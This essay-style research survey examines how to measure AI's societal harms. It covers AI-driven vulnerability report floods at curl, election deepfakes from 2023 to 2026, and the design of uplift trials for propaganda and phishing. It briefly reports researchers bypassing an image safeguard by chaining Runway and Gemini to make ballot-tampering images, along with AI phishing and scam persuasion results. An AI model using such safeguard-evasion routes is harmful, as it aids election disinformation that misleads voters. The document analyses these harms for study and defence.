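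Then the reports got better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that invented reports were no longer a problem after March, and that 15% to 16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI. A larger share than before also described ordinary bugs. But reports arrived about twice as fast as in 2025. According to a post that Willison (2026) quotes, the rate by May was four to five times that of 2024, and Stenberg's wife was worried about the hours the work took. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* counted about ten new reports a day in one week in October.

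Reports took longer to handle as they became more accurate. Maintainers need hours or days to assess one, and better reports take longer, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Maintainers also can't refuse to assess them. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring a real flaw because AI found it would betray curl's users.

A test of how accurately models report security flaws would have shown them improving throughout 2026, while the strain on curl's maintainers got worse. The reports also did some good, because curl's users benefit when the project fixes real flaws. This account comes mostly from Stenberg, although people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. The reporters generally meant to help, but someone who wanted to bury genuine complaints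 could deliberately overload a police tip line or a platform's abuse desk in the same way.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, provide a way to organise the possible responses. They trace harm through five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Developers and governments can intervene in the first two steps by changing which capabilities exist and who has them. Adaptation means reducing the damage while holding those two steps fixed. It takes three forms:

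- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or more costly.
- **Defence** reduces the initial harm once the use has happened.
- **Remedy** reduces the damage that follows from the initial harm.

The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets. The table adds two of the cases above, with possible measures that are not from the paper.

| Form of adaptation | Deceptive emails (Bernardi and colleagues) | False report that moves markets | Flood of reports to a software project |
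|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make staff contact details harder to find | Protect news agencies' accounts from takeover | Limit how much each person can submit |
| Defence | Train staff, and require a colleague's approval for access to sensitive files | Make trading programs wait for a second source | Sort reports so that maintainers see the urgent ones first |
| Remedy | Plant false documents among the real ones | Issue a quick denial | Release emergency fixes for flaws that attackers have used |

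A measure can take effect at a different stage from the one at which an institution carries it out. Bernardi and colleagues class punishment as avoidance because its main value is to deter the next offender, so the fine for the forged Biden calls counts as avoidance.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation will matter more as AI spreads. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and a company's claim two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more organisations can build a given capability. Some will release it without safeguards, and users can remove the safeguards that others include, which leaves the institutions that deal with the output as the main protection.

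The framework helps people think of measures but does not rank them. Bernardi and colleagues say they make no claims about the merits of their examples, and they do not estimate how much damage any of them would prevent. They also recommend a repeating cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring the result. This cycle may be too slow for AI. They point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

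The measures can also compete for the same people's time. A platform that investigates every suspicious account has fewer people to answer appeals, and curl's maintainers had to put off other work on the program to read reports. Even if each defence is sensible, one institution may not be able to run them all at once.

### Whether stronger AI helps defenders as much

Greater capability need not mean more harm if better models help institutions as much as they help wrongdoers. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage AI companies to develop defensive systems and provide access to them. They reason that widely available models may lag behind the best ones, which would let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

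This is an argument against fearing capable models, but it doesn't make capability scores good predictors of harm. In the product model, a score predicts harm less well if the share of damage averted rises with capability.

The curl project shows both the promise and the limits of defensive AI. It uses AI tools to review its own code, and it asked to join a scanning service run by Anthropic. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service disclosed 45 vulnerabilities in a single email on 5 November 2026. The service rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low. Each came with a way to reproduce it, and many had a suggested fix. In a comment on *High-Quality Chaos*, a developer of HAProxy, another widely used program, said that such tools were clearing a backlog of old flaws and might leave less work in future.

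Stenberg says people have to decide whether a fault is a vulnerability and how serious it is, because AI is still bad at judging this. In April, Stenberg also warned that attackers could use the same tools to find flaws before overstretched projects fixed them, and that users would take even longer to install the fixes.

Defenders against socially mediated harm are also at a disadvantage because a denial deals with only one rumour and has to reach the people who heard it, whereas a software patch removes a flaw from every copy that people update. AI could still speed up some defences. A model with access to photographs of the Pentagon might have detected within seconds that the 2023 picture showed a different building. Other defences gain little from better models. AP needed somebody with the authority to disown a tweet, and the Arup employee needed to call head office before sending the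 money.

### The cost of reacting too strongly

Precautions also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who criticises arXiv's limit, argues that moderators' capacity now determines how much science enters the record each month. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days, and the limit treats that person's third good paper the same as spam. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. But without a limit, the same researcher's first paper might wait weeks behind other people's poor ones.

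curl's responses carried risks for its users. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would handle no vulnerability reports in July, except for customers with paid support. In early August Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers had recovered, and no emergency had come up. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, and a few quiet weeks are weak evidence, since an attacker can keep a flaw secret for much longer.

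In October the project decided to handle reports of low and medium severity in public. More than 90% of recent reports had turned out to be below high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that outsiders will share the work, but acknowledges that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the less severe flaws.

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on both the harm it prevents and the number of legitimate cases it affects. Suppose a company makes 20,000 large payments a year and spends $50 of staff time confirming each by phone. The calls cost $1 million a year, so they pay for themselves if they prevent one theft of $25 million every 25 years. Better deepfakes would make such thefts more likely without making the calls more expensive. By contrast, a limit on paper submissions would hold back more good papers as AI improves, because honest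 researchers could work faster.

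## Elections from 2024 to 2026 as a test of the predictions

Elections come closest to a real test of the forecast that better AI generators would do more damage. Nearly half of the world's population had a chance to vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, soon after convincing text, images and cloned voices became cheap to produce, and many people had made predictions in advance. The test is rough because nobody can rerun an election without AI to see what would have changed.

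### Forecasts for 2024

Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, warned that deepfakes of politicians were "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Calvet-Bademunt, who writes for the think tank The Future of Free Speech. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk. *Don't Panic Yet*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

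Few of these forecasts specified the size of the effect, which makes them hard to score. The computer scientist Hany Farid wrote in August 2024 that AI misinformation would "definitely impact the 2024 election" but that nobody knew by how much (Farid and McIsaac (2024), in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*), so his forecast would have been correct even if the misinformation had changed only one vote.

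Brookings made a more precise argument by comparing false stories to lottery tickets, because somebody who buys enough eventually wins. If each fake has an independent chance p of changing a result, the chance that at least one of n fakes does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 1,000, 40 fakes give a chance of about 4%, and 700 give about 50%. But fakes compete for the same attention, so the 700th is probably less likely to change a result than the first. Brookings said the assumptions needed rigorous testing.

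Other researchers predicted that little would change. Simon, Altay and Hugo Mercier published their doubts in 2023, and Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that making content easier to produce would not solve the problem of distributing it. They made these predictions before they knew the results, so their later reviews are more than hindsight, although they were assessing their own predictions.

### What the reviews counted

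The best-known review is Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. All its cases come from WIRED's database of political uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world. For each case, Kapoor and Narayanan judged whether the maker meant to deceive and, if so, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a voice clone to read out typed messages, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive people about politics. They estimated that Photoshop experts, video editors or voice actors could have produced each deceptive item for a few hundred dollars at most.

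The marginal risk of a single forgery is therefore small. The magician who forged the Biden call needed 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, but a campaign that can pay for thousands of phone calls can also afford an impersonator. The saving would matter more to someone who wanted 1,000 different clips, which would cost $300,000 at $300 each and $1,000 at $1 each. The review covers only what people made in 2024, so it provides little evidence about tools that can hold a conversation with each voter.

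A more basic weakness is that a database of known cases omits any fake that fooled everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database they used may have many gaps, but note that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, begun in September 2023, had only 133 entries. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, used another database and also found that deceptive deepfakes were only a fraction of the political ones, even during election periods.

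Government Technology reports that the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, examined more than 100 national elections held since 2023, found AI interference in 19, and saw no clear sign that candidates had done much better or worse than the polls suggested. The institute published these figures in May 2024, six months before the US presidential election.

Comparing results with polls can reveal a large swing in the last few days. It is much less useful for small effects, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on each party's share. It also misses any effect that builds up over months, since the polls will already include it.

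Simon and Altay relied partly on the work of fact-checkers. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers reviewed on its platforms during the 2024 elections. At the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts, the share was 1.35% of 1,695 checks, or about 23 items. These figures are shares of items, not of views. If one false item in 100 came from AI but drew 50 times the usual audience, it would account for about a third of all views. Government Technology also notes that Meta has an interest in a low figure.

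Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections but not subtle ones. They reason that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, even poor data would have shown it. Earlier research also made a large effect unlikely. An analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections estimated that the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero.

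The most prominent false stories that spread in 2024 didn't need generative AI. PolitiFact cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who said that AI did not drive the false stories about pet-eating or hurricane relief.

### The Slovak recording of 2023

People who believe that a deepfake has already decided an election usually cite Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The country's pre-election ban on campaigning had started or was about to, which made it harder to reply. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* lists fabricated events that are difficult to debunk and last-minute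 attempts to deter voters among the main dangers of AI in elections.

Smer, former prime minister Robert Fico's party, won with about 23% of the vote. Progressive Slovakia got about 18%, although exit polls had put it slightly ahead.

The gap between the exit polls and the result is weak evidence that the recording mattered. Pollsters interviewed people who had voted after the recording spread, so any effect on their votes should have appeared in the exit polls too. The gap more likely reflects errors in sampling or voters who would not admit to supporting Smer. Polls from before the recording would be a better comparison, but they disagreed about who was ahead.

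Smer's lead over Progressive Slovakia was nearly 150,000 votes. To produce that lead, the recording would have had to move about 75,000 voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or keep about 150,000 Progressive Slovakia supporters at home. If 500,000 voters heard it, which is only an assumption, 15% of them would have had to switch. That is a large share for one clip that its targets immediately denied.

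An election result can also change without a different party coming first. Fico governed in a coalition, and one of the partners, the Slovak National Party, cleared the 5% threshold for seats by less than a percentage point, so a much smaller shift in votes could have changed the government. Nobody has shown that the recording caused such a shift, but it cannot be ruled out without records of who heard the recording.

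Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who studied the case in 2024, think the debate about the result distracts from why people were receptive. They point to low trust in institutions and to politicians who spread misinformation themselves. On this view, the same recording might have had little effect in a country where the public was less suspicious, however good the voice clone was.

### Tests of chatbots before the 2026 midterms

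The tools were much better by the US midterm elections of November 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran between February and August that year.

The researchers first collected false claims from the biographies and social media feeds of people who deny election results, and sent them to six chatbots as text. All six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual errors. For example, Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

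The safeguards on images, video and audio were much weaker. Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing false content, such as a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, or a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most of the chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves.

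A second round in October gave mixed results. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. But ChatGPT now answered requests for images of election fraud with cartoons. The researchers also got around one safeguard by using two products together, which a misuse evaluation of either product alone would have missed. Runway, an image and video generator, drew a scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, and Gemini then put the ballots back.

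The image tests correctly showed what anyone could make, but they give little idea of how campaigns used AI in 2026. The best-documented fakes were paid adverts about candidates.

The text tests are closer to the outcome that matters, because voters read the chatbot's answers directly. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election details in an AI search summary. A chatbot that rejects false claims may do these people some good. But most voters probably ask about candidates and polling places more often than about rigged voting machines, so the tests cover only a small part of what they read.

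### AI adverts in the midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, first reported on AI adverts in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (May 2026). It looked for AI disclosures in adverts, followed news reports, and had its staff flag likely cases for the team to confirm. The table shows how the total grew. The November figure comes from a Poynter article summarised in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), and may not use exactly the same method.

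| Period | AI adverts found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 election cycle | Not reported | $50,000 |
| 2026 cycle, to late May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| 2026 cycle, to early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 2026 cycle, to October | 220 | Over $137 million |
| 2026 cycle, to November | Not reported | $187 million |

All the 2026 totals are probably too low, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and the project's staff cannot always recognise AI. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the project's September count, found that 69% of the adverts did not disclose their use of AI. Republican candidates or groups supporting them had paid for 80% of the adverts.

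Spending rose more than 2,700-fold between the 2024 cycle and October 2026. Better tools cannot explain an increase of that size, because campaigns could already make convincing fakes in 2024. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which political actors were wary of generative AI because they feared backlash from the press and the public. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had helped normalize the practice. If she is right, a change in norms led campaigns to use a capability they already had.

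Campaigns spent the $137 million on showing the adverts, an average of about $620,000 each, rather than on AI. They would presumably have spent most of it on ordinary adverts otherwise. The figure indicates that many people saw AI content, but the extra harm depends on whether an AI advert has a greater effect than the one it replaced.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was among the most frequent targets. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released a video in which an AI-generated Talarico spoke to the camera, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). His opponent, Ken Paxton, later used another synthetic Talarico in an advert. Walker reports that the advert was based on things Talarico had really said, but changed some of the wording and left out some context.

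Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that, after heavy losses across the country, Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use AI. The losses don't show that the adverts had no effect, because Talarico might have won by more without them. Most of the adverts also supported one party, and there could be many other reasons why that party had a bad year.

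The adverts may even have hurt their sponsors. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes growing evidence that such adverts can backfire. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Walker that Paxton might have done better to present the real quotations on their own, since voters on both the right and the left distrust AI. If an advert turns some voters against its target and others against its sponsor, the average effect can be close to zero even if many voters reacted.

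### No effect, no detectable effect, or a different effect

The common verdict that AI made no difference to these elections combines three claims: that AI changed no result, that researchers could not detect a change, and that AI had effects other than those people had predicted.

It is very hard to show that AI changed no result, because a few votes can decide a close race. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. An effect on one voter in 10,000 could have reversed that. According to Calvet-Bademunt, up to 20,000 people received the forged Biden call. If it had kept 1% of them at home, as in the made-up example of a cloned-voice call, it would have prevented up to 200 votes. That would not matter in most statewide races, but it is more than a third of the Florida margin.

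The claim that no effect was detectable has much better support, but it reflects the limits of the methods as well as the weakness of AI. To detect a change of 0.1 percentage points in a candidate's support in a nearly even race, researchers would need about 3.9 million voters in each of two groups, by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). *Don't Panic Yet* describes an experiment with an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters, which was large enough to find small effects on turnout. Few researchers can afford an experiment that large, and an effect too small for it to detect could still decide a state.

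The election record is also too small to rule out rare but serious harms. If the Turing Institute was right that AI clearly changed none of about 100 elections, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the standard 95% limit, or 15% among the 19 elections with AI interference. Even a 3% rate would be a serious harm, because it would mean one changed national result in every 33 elections. The lottery argument assumes that each fake has a small chance of success, so 35 deceptive political cases without a proven success hardly test it. Those cases do count heavily against the forecast of an atomic bomb, which implied large and frequent effects.

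Better data from platforms would help, because researchers rarely know who saw a fake or how often. But even a complete record of views would not show how fakes affected voters. Simon and Altay stress in *Generative AI and elections* that people who see a lot of misinformation tend to go looking for it. They therefore differ from other voters before they see anything. To isolate the effect of the content, researchers would need a platform to show or withhold it at random, or an accident that did the same.

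The evidence for other effects is suggestive but thin. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that deepfakes in 2024 seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties and confirming false or misleading views of candidates. A poll of voting intentions would miss this if those voters had already chosen a side. People can also come to doubt real photographs, as when some claimed that Kamala Harris had faked pictures of a large crowd (Atlantic Council, 2024). Candidates also have to spend time answering fakes. Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat running for Congress in Wisconsin, sent her opponent a cease-and-desist letter over a series of AI adverts (Walker, 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*).

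These effects might matter more than a few changed votes, but they support the original forecasts only where the forecasters named them in advance. If any effect counted as confirmation, the forecasts could never be wrong. Researchers also need measurements from before AI content became common. For hostility and trust, they would have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that divided Americans in those years.

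Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI-supported conspiracy theories are part of the cause. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers who met days before the midterms wanted officials to have more resources and better coordination with AI companies. They met too early to assess what happened on polling day.

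Meanwhile, the federal government had withdrawn much of the training, free security services and information-sharing it used to offer, and Norden said that many officials no longer trusted it enough to accept help. State election administrators told Hendrix that the states had largely made up for the loss. AI generators improved between 2024 and 2026 while the institutions that respond to them lost federal support, so even if threats against officials clearly rose, it would be unclear how much of the rise came from better AI.

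## How uplift studies could include an audience and a defender

Unlike election records, an experiment can separate the effect of better AI from the effect of weaker institutions by varying one and holding the other fixed. Uplift studies already do this for the work of a single AI user, and researchers could extend them to the people who receive that work and those who try to limit the damage.

### Random assignment, ordinary tools, a task and an endpoint

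In a standard uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants to a group that may use AI or a control group that has only ordinary tools, usually the internet. They then compare the groups on an endpoint, the outcome they chose in advance to measure success. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than people who don't.

Recent biology studies show how much the result depends on the endpoint. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. But for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. A study that stopped at an early step would probably have reported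 an advantage for AI.

Novices gained far more on problems they could solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the best answers from them.

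Sample and setting matter too. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025), a pilot with ten people, three of the five participants with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) used expert-graded written plans as its endpoint and confirmed a material gain in only one of four weapon domains.

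### The 2026 guidelines for randomised trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for experiments of this kind. They cover five questions:

- **Construct validity:** does the endpoint measure what the researchers care about?
- **Internal validity:** did access to AI cause the difference?
- **External validity:** to which people, tasks and settings does the finding apply?
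- **Statistical conclusion validity:** is the evidence strong and precise enough?
- **Transparency:** can other people check and repeat the work?

People in the control group may use AI anyway. This contamination threatens internal validity because it makes the groups more alike and can hide a real effect. Hong and colleagues blocked AI services on the control group's devices and network, but four of the group's 76 members still reported using AI occasionally. Zhang and colleagues had to keep their control group away from the AI summaries in ordinary search results. The guidelines recommend tracking what participants actually use, keeping the model version constant, and giving both groups the same interface apart from the AI.

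They also ask that new claims about the effects of AI meet a stricter statistical standard than usual, a p-value below 0.005. This means that if AI had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 200 trials. The usual threshold is 1 in 20. They reason that early false alarms could mislead a young field whose results feed into decisions about releasing models.

Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. The guidelines focus on how well people perform with AI, so a study could follow all 33 and still measure only the user's work. The paper warns that a sound experiment with a badly chosen outcome gives "a credible answer to the wrong question".

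### What happens after the product is finished

An uplift study of propaganda would usually take a finished article or a count of articles as its endpoint. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a real state-backed website, found that the site published more articles on a wider range of topics after it adopted AI. This is useful evidence about production, but the articles only begin to do harm when somebody reads them.

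Two hiring experiments show that producing better or more documents doesn't reliably predict how recipients will respond. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) found that employers on an online job market who were offered AI-written drafts were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing. The number of matches between employers and workers did not rise, partly because the extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring. But *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) found that writing help for jobseekers raised their chance of being hired by 8%. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the documents alone.

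*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) tested adverts on an audience as well as on raters. The experiment randomly assigned 2,234 people to write adverts for a think tank's report, either with another person or with an AI agent. The people working with AI produced 50% more adverts each, and independent raters scored their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale. The researchers then ran 2,000 of the adverts on X, where they received about 4.9 million views. Adverts from the two kinds of team got almost the same number of clicks per view.

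Each extra point for text quality was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, so a gain of 0.32 points would correspond to only about 1% more. The AI teams also chose slightly less appealing images. A test that measured only text quality would have found clear uplift that made almost no difference to the audience. Because the study compared the AI teams with pairs of people, it does not show what AI adds for someone working alone.

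### Phishing, scams and propaganda tested on recipients

Phishing researchers have gone furthest in measuring what recipients do. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) sent 101 participants different kinds of email and recorded who clicked on the link. The click rate was 12% for the control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with.

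*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a much larger test inside a university, which involved about 9,000 people according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026). Overall, recipients opened the email, clicked on the link and entered data at similar rates whether a person or a model had written it. But the test covered only three scenarios, apparently with one human-written and one AI-written email in each. With thousands of recipients, the test can measure precisely how well those emails worked, but it provides much less evidence about AI-written emails in general.

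Other studies measure only what people say they would do. In a pilot, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people ranked text messages written for them and marked which ones they would click on. They marked 28.0% of the AI messages and 21.3% of those by novice human authors. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that readers rated AI emails as realistic and not very suspicious, which is even weaker evidence.

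*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied scams by having 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human partner 18%. Few other studies have measured a real action after a relationship this long. But the sample was very small, and the two partners recommended different apps, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted.

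Propaganda studies have mostly measured belief. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* compared real propaganda with articles by GPT-3. A person discarded two of the 18 AI articles because they did not make the intended point. Among people who read the rest, 45.6% agreed with the propaganda's claim, a share statistically indistinguishable from that for the originals. In an experiment summarised in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 697 people were slightly worse at recognising false tweets when GPT-3 had written them, scoring 0.89 on average against 0.92.

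Most of these studies compare an AI's messages with a person's. An uplift study measures how much better a person does with AI, which also depends on how the person uses it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this. In its experiment, 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs both alone and with AI, and 11,091 readers judged them without knowing which were which. Readers found the same writers more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more informative (by 23.4) when they used AI. The writers changed the AI's draft only 23% of the time. But every writer worked alone first, so the experiment did not compare people who had AI from the start with people who never had it.

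Uplift studies rarely include a defender. *Sword and Shield* (Lim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It had 25 people play a game in groups of five on a simulated forum. One player spread false content, one moderated the forum, and the other three tried to work out who was lying. Every player had a chatbot, so the game shows how each side uses AI but not how much AI changes the result.

### Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

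Marginal risk is the difference between two expected harms:

marginal risk = expected harm with the AI − expected harm with existing means

AI can increase harm by raising any factor in the product model (effect per person, exposure or the share of damage not averted), but a fall in another factor can offset the increase.

How much uplift the AI provides depends on what counts as existing means. In the phishing test with 101 people, the automated AI emails had a click rate 42 percentage points higher than the control emails but no higher than the experts' emails. A criminal who would otherwise send something like the control email therefore gains a great deal from the AI, while one who can already write like an expert gets no more clicks per email but may save time.

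The comparison also has to change as AI spreads. A study of how much harm AI adds in total needs a control group with no AI. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to compare it with the models that people can already use. Researchers can answer both questions by randomising participants to three groups: no AI, a widely available older model, and the new model.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind measures only how much AI helps people who have already decided to act, because every participant is told to attempt the task. It does not show how many more people would try because the work had become easier. The job market experiment suggests that this group could be large but less committed.

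### A two-stage design

A two-stage trial could measure what AI adds at each step from production to belief. In the first stage, researchers recruit operators to play propagandists and randomly decide which ones may use AI. Each operator has two hours to write social media posts promoting a harmless, invented claim, such as a rumour that a fictional town will rename its library. The researchers count each operator's posts and have independent raters judge their quality. The difference between the groups is the output uplift, and an ordinary uplift study would stop after measuring it.

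In the second stage, the researchers place the posts among unrelated ones in a mock social media feed and randomly assign each reader to see one operator's posts. Readers can scroll past any post. A separate group sees the feed without any operator's posts, which shows how many people would believe the claim anyway. Afterwards, all readers answer questions about several claims, including true ones, and have a chance to act, for example by sharing a post. The researchers should count everyone assigned to a feed, including those who never noticed the posts, because propaganda can fail by being ignored.

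The researchers also randomly decide whether each reader's feed has a moderator, who can remove posts, or a fact-checker, who can add corrections. The feed needs a button for reporting posts, because real moderators rely partly on readers' reports. Reporting a phishing message can protect more people than deleting it. But in a survey, *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people who did not intend to click became less likely to report messages, compared with deleting them, as the messages became more personal.

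The table shows made-up results for the share of readers who believe the rumour.

| Operators' posts in the feed | No moderator | Moderator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Written without AI | 16% | 12% |
| Written with AI | 20% | 13% |

Without a moderator, operators raise belief by 6 percentage points on their own and by 10 with AI, so AI adds 4 points. With a moderator, they raise it by 2 points on their own and by 3 with AI, so AI adds 1 point. Moderation therefore removes three quarters of what AI adds. A study that tested only the AI posts, in a feed with no moderator, would report an effect of 10 points, ten times what AI adds in a moderated feed.

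Dividing assisted by unassisted performance, as Vaccaro and colleagues do, would obscure this. The ratio is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, without a moderator and 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5, with one. It barely changes, although the number of extra believers AI creates falls from four to one. Researchers should report the difference as well as the ratio.

The rule for filling the feed could change the trial's result. Suppose operators with AI each write 30 posts in the time that others write 20. If the feed shows five posts from every operator, the trial measures only the quality of the posts. If it shows a quarter of what each operator wrote, readers see an average of 7.5 posts from each operator with AI and 5 from each of the others, so the result also includes the effect of volume. Neither rule is realistic enough to show how much exposure AI would bring outside the trial, which also depends on accounts, money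 and platforms.

The other is the moderator's workload. A moderator who can check 200 posts could review everything from ten operators without AI, but only two thirds of the 300 posts from ten operators with it. If the same moderator handled both groups, the extra posts from the AI group would take up time needed for the group without AI, so more of that group's posts would get through and the two groups would look more alike than they should. Each moderator should therefore handle posts from only one group.

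The trial would also test directly whether capability scores predict social effects. Researchers could calculate the correlation between each operator's quality rating from the first stage and their measured effect on readers from the second. With forty operators, the estimate would be rough, because an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.56. Combining several trials could narrow that interval.

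### Why 2,000 readers count as 580

Suppose the trial has 40 operators, half of them with AI, and 50 readers for each operator. Some operators write better than others, so readers who see the same operator's posts tend to respond alike, and the 2,000 readers do not provide 2,000 independent pieces of evidence about AI. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the variation in readers' responses that comes from differences between operators in the same group.

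With m readers per operator and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the design effect is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Dividing 2,000 by 3.45 gives about 580, so the trial is as precise as one with 580 independent readers.

Adding readers helps much less than adding operators, as the table shows for the same intraclass correlation.

| Operators | Readers per operator | Total readers | Design effect | Equivalent independent readers |
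|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 3.45 | 580 |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 25.95 | 771 |
| 80 | 25 | 2,000 | 2.20 | 909 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.45 | 1,379 |

With 40 operators, no number of readers could count as more than 800 independent readers. The figure of 0.05 is also an assumption. At 0.01 the original 2,000 readers would count as about 1,340, and at 0.10 as about 340. A pilot study could estimate the true value, which researchers should publish under the 2026 guidelines so that others can plan their own trials. Sharing a moderator also makes readers' results more similar, because they all depend on that person's judgement.

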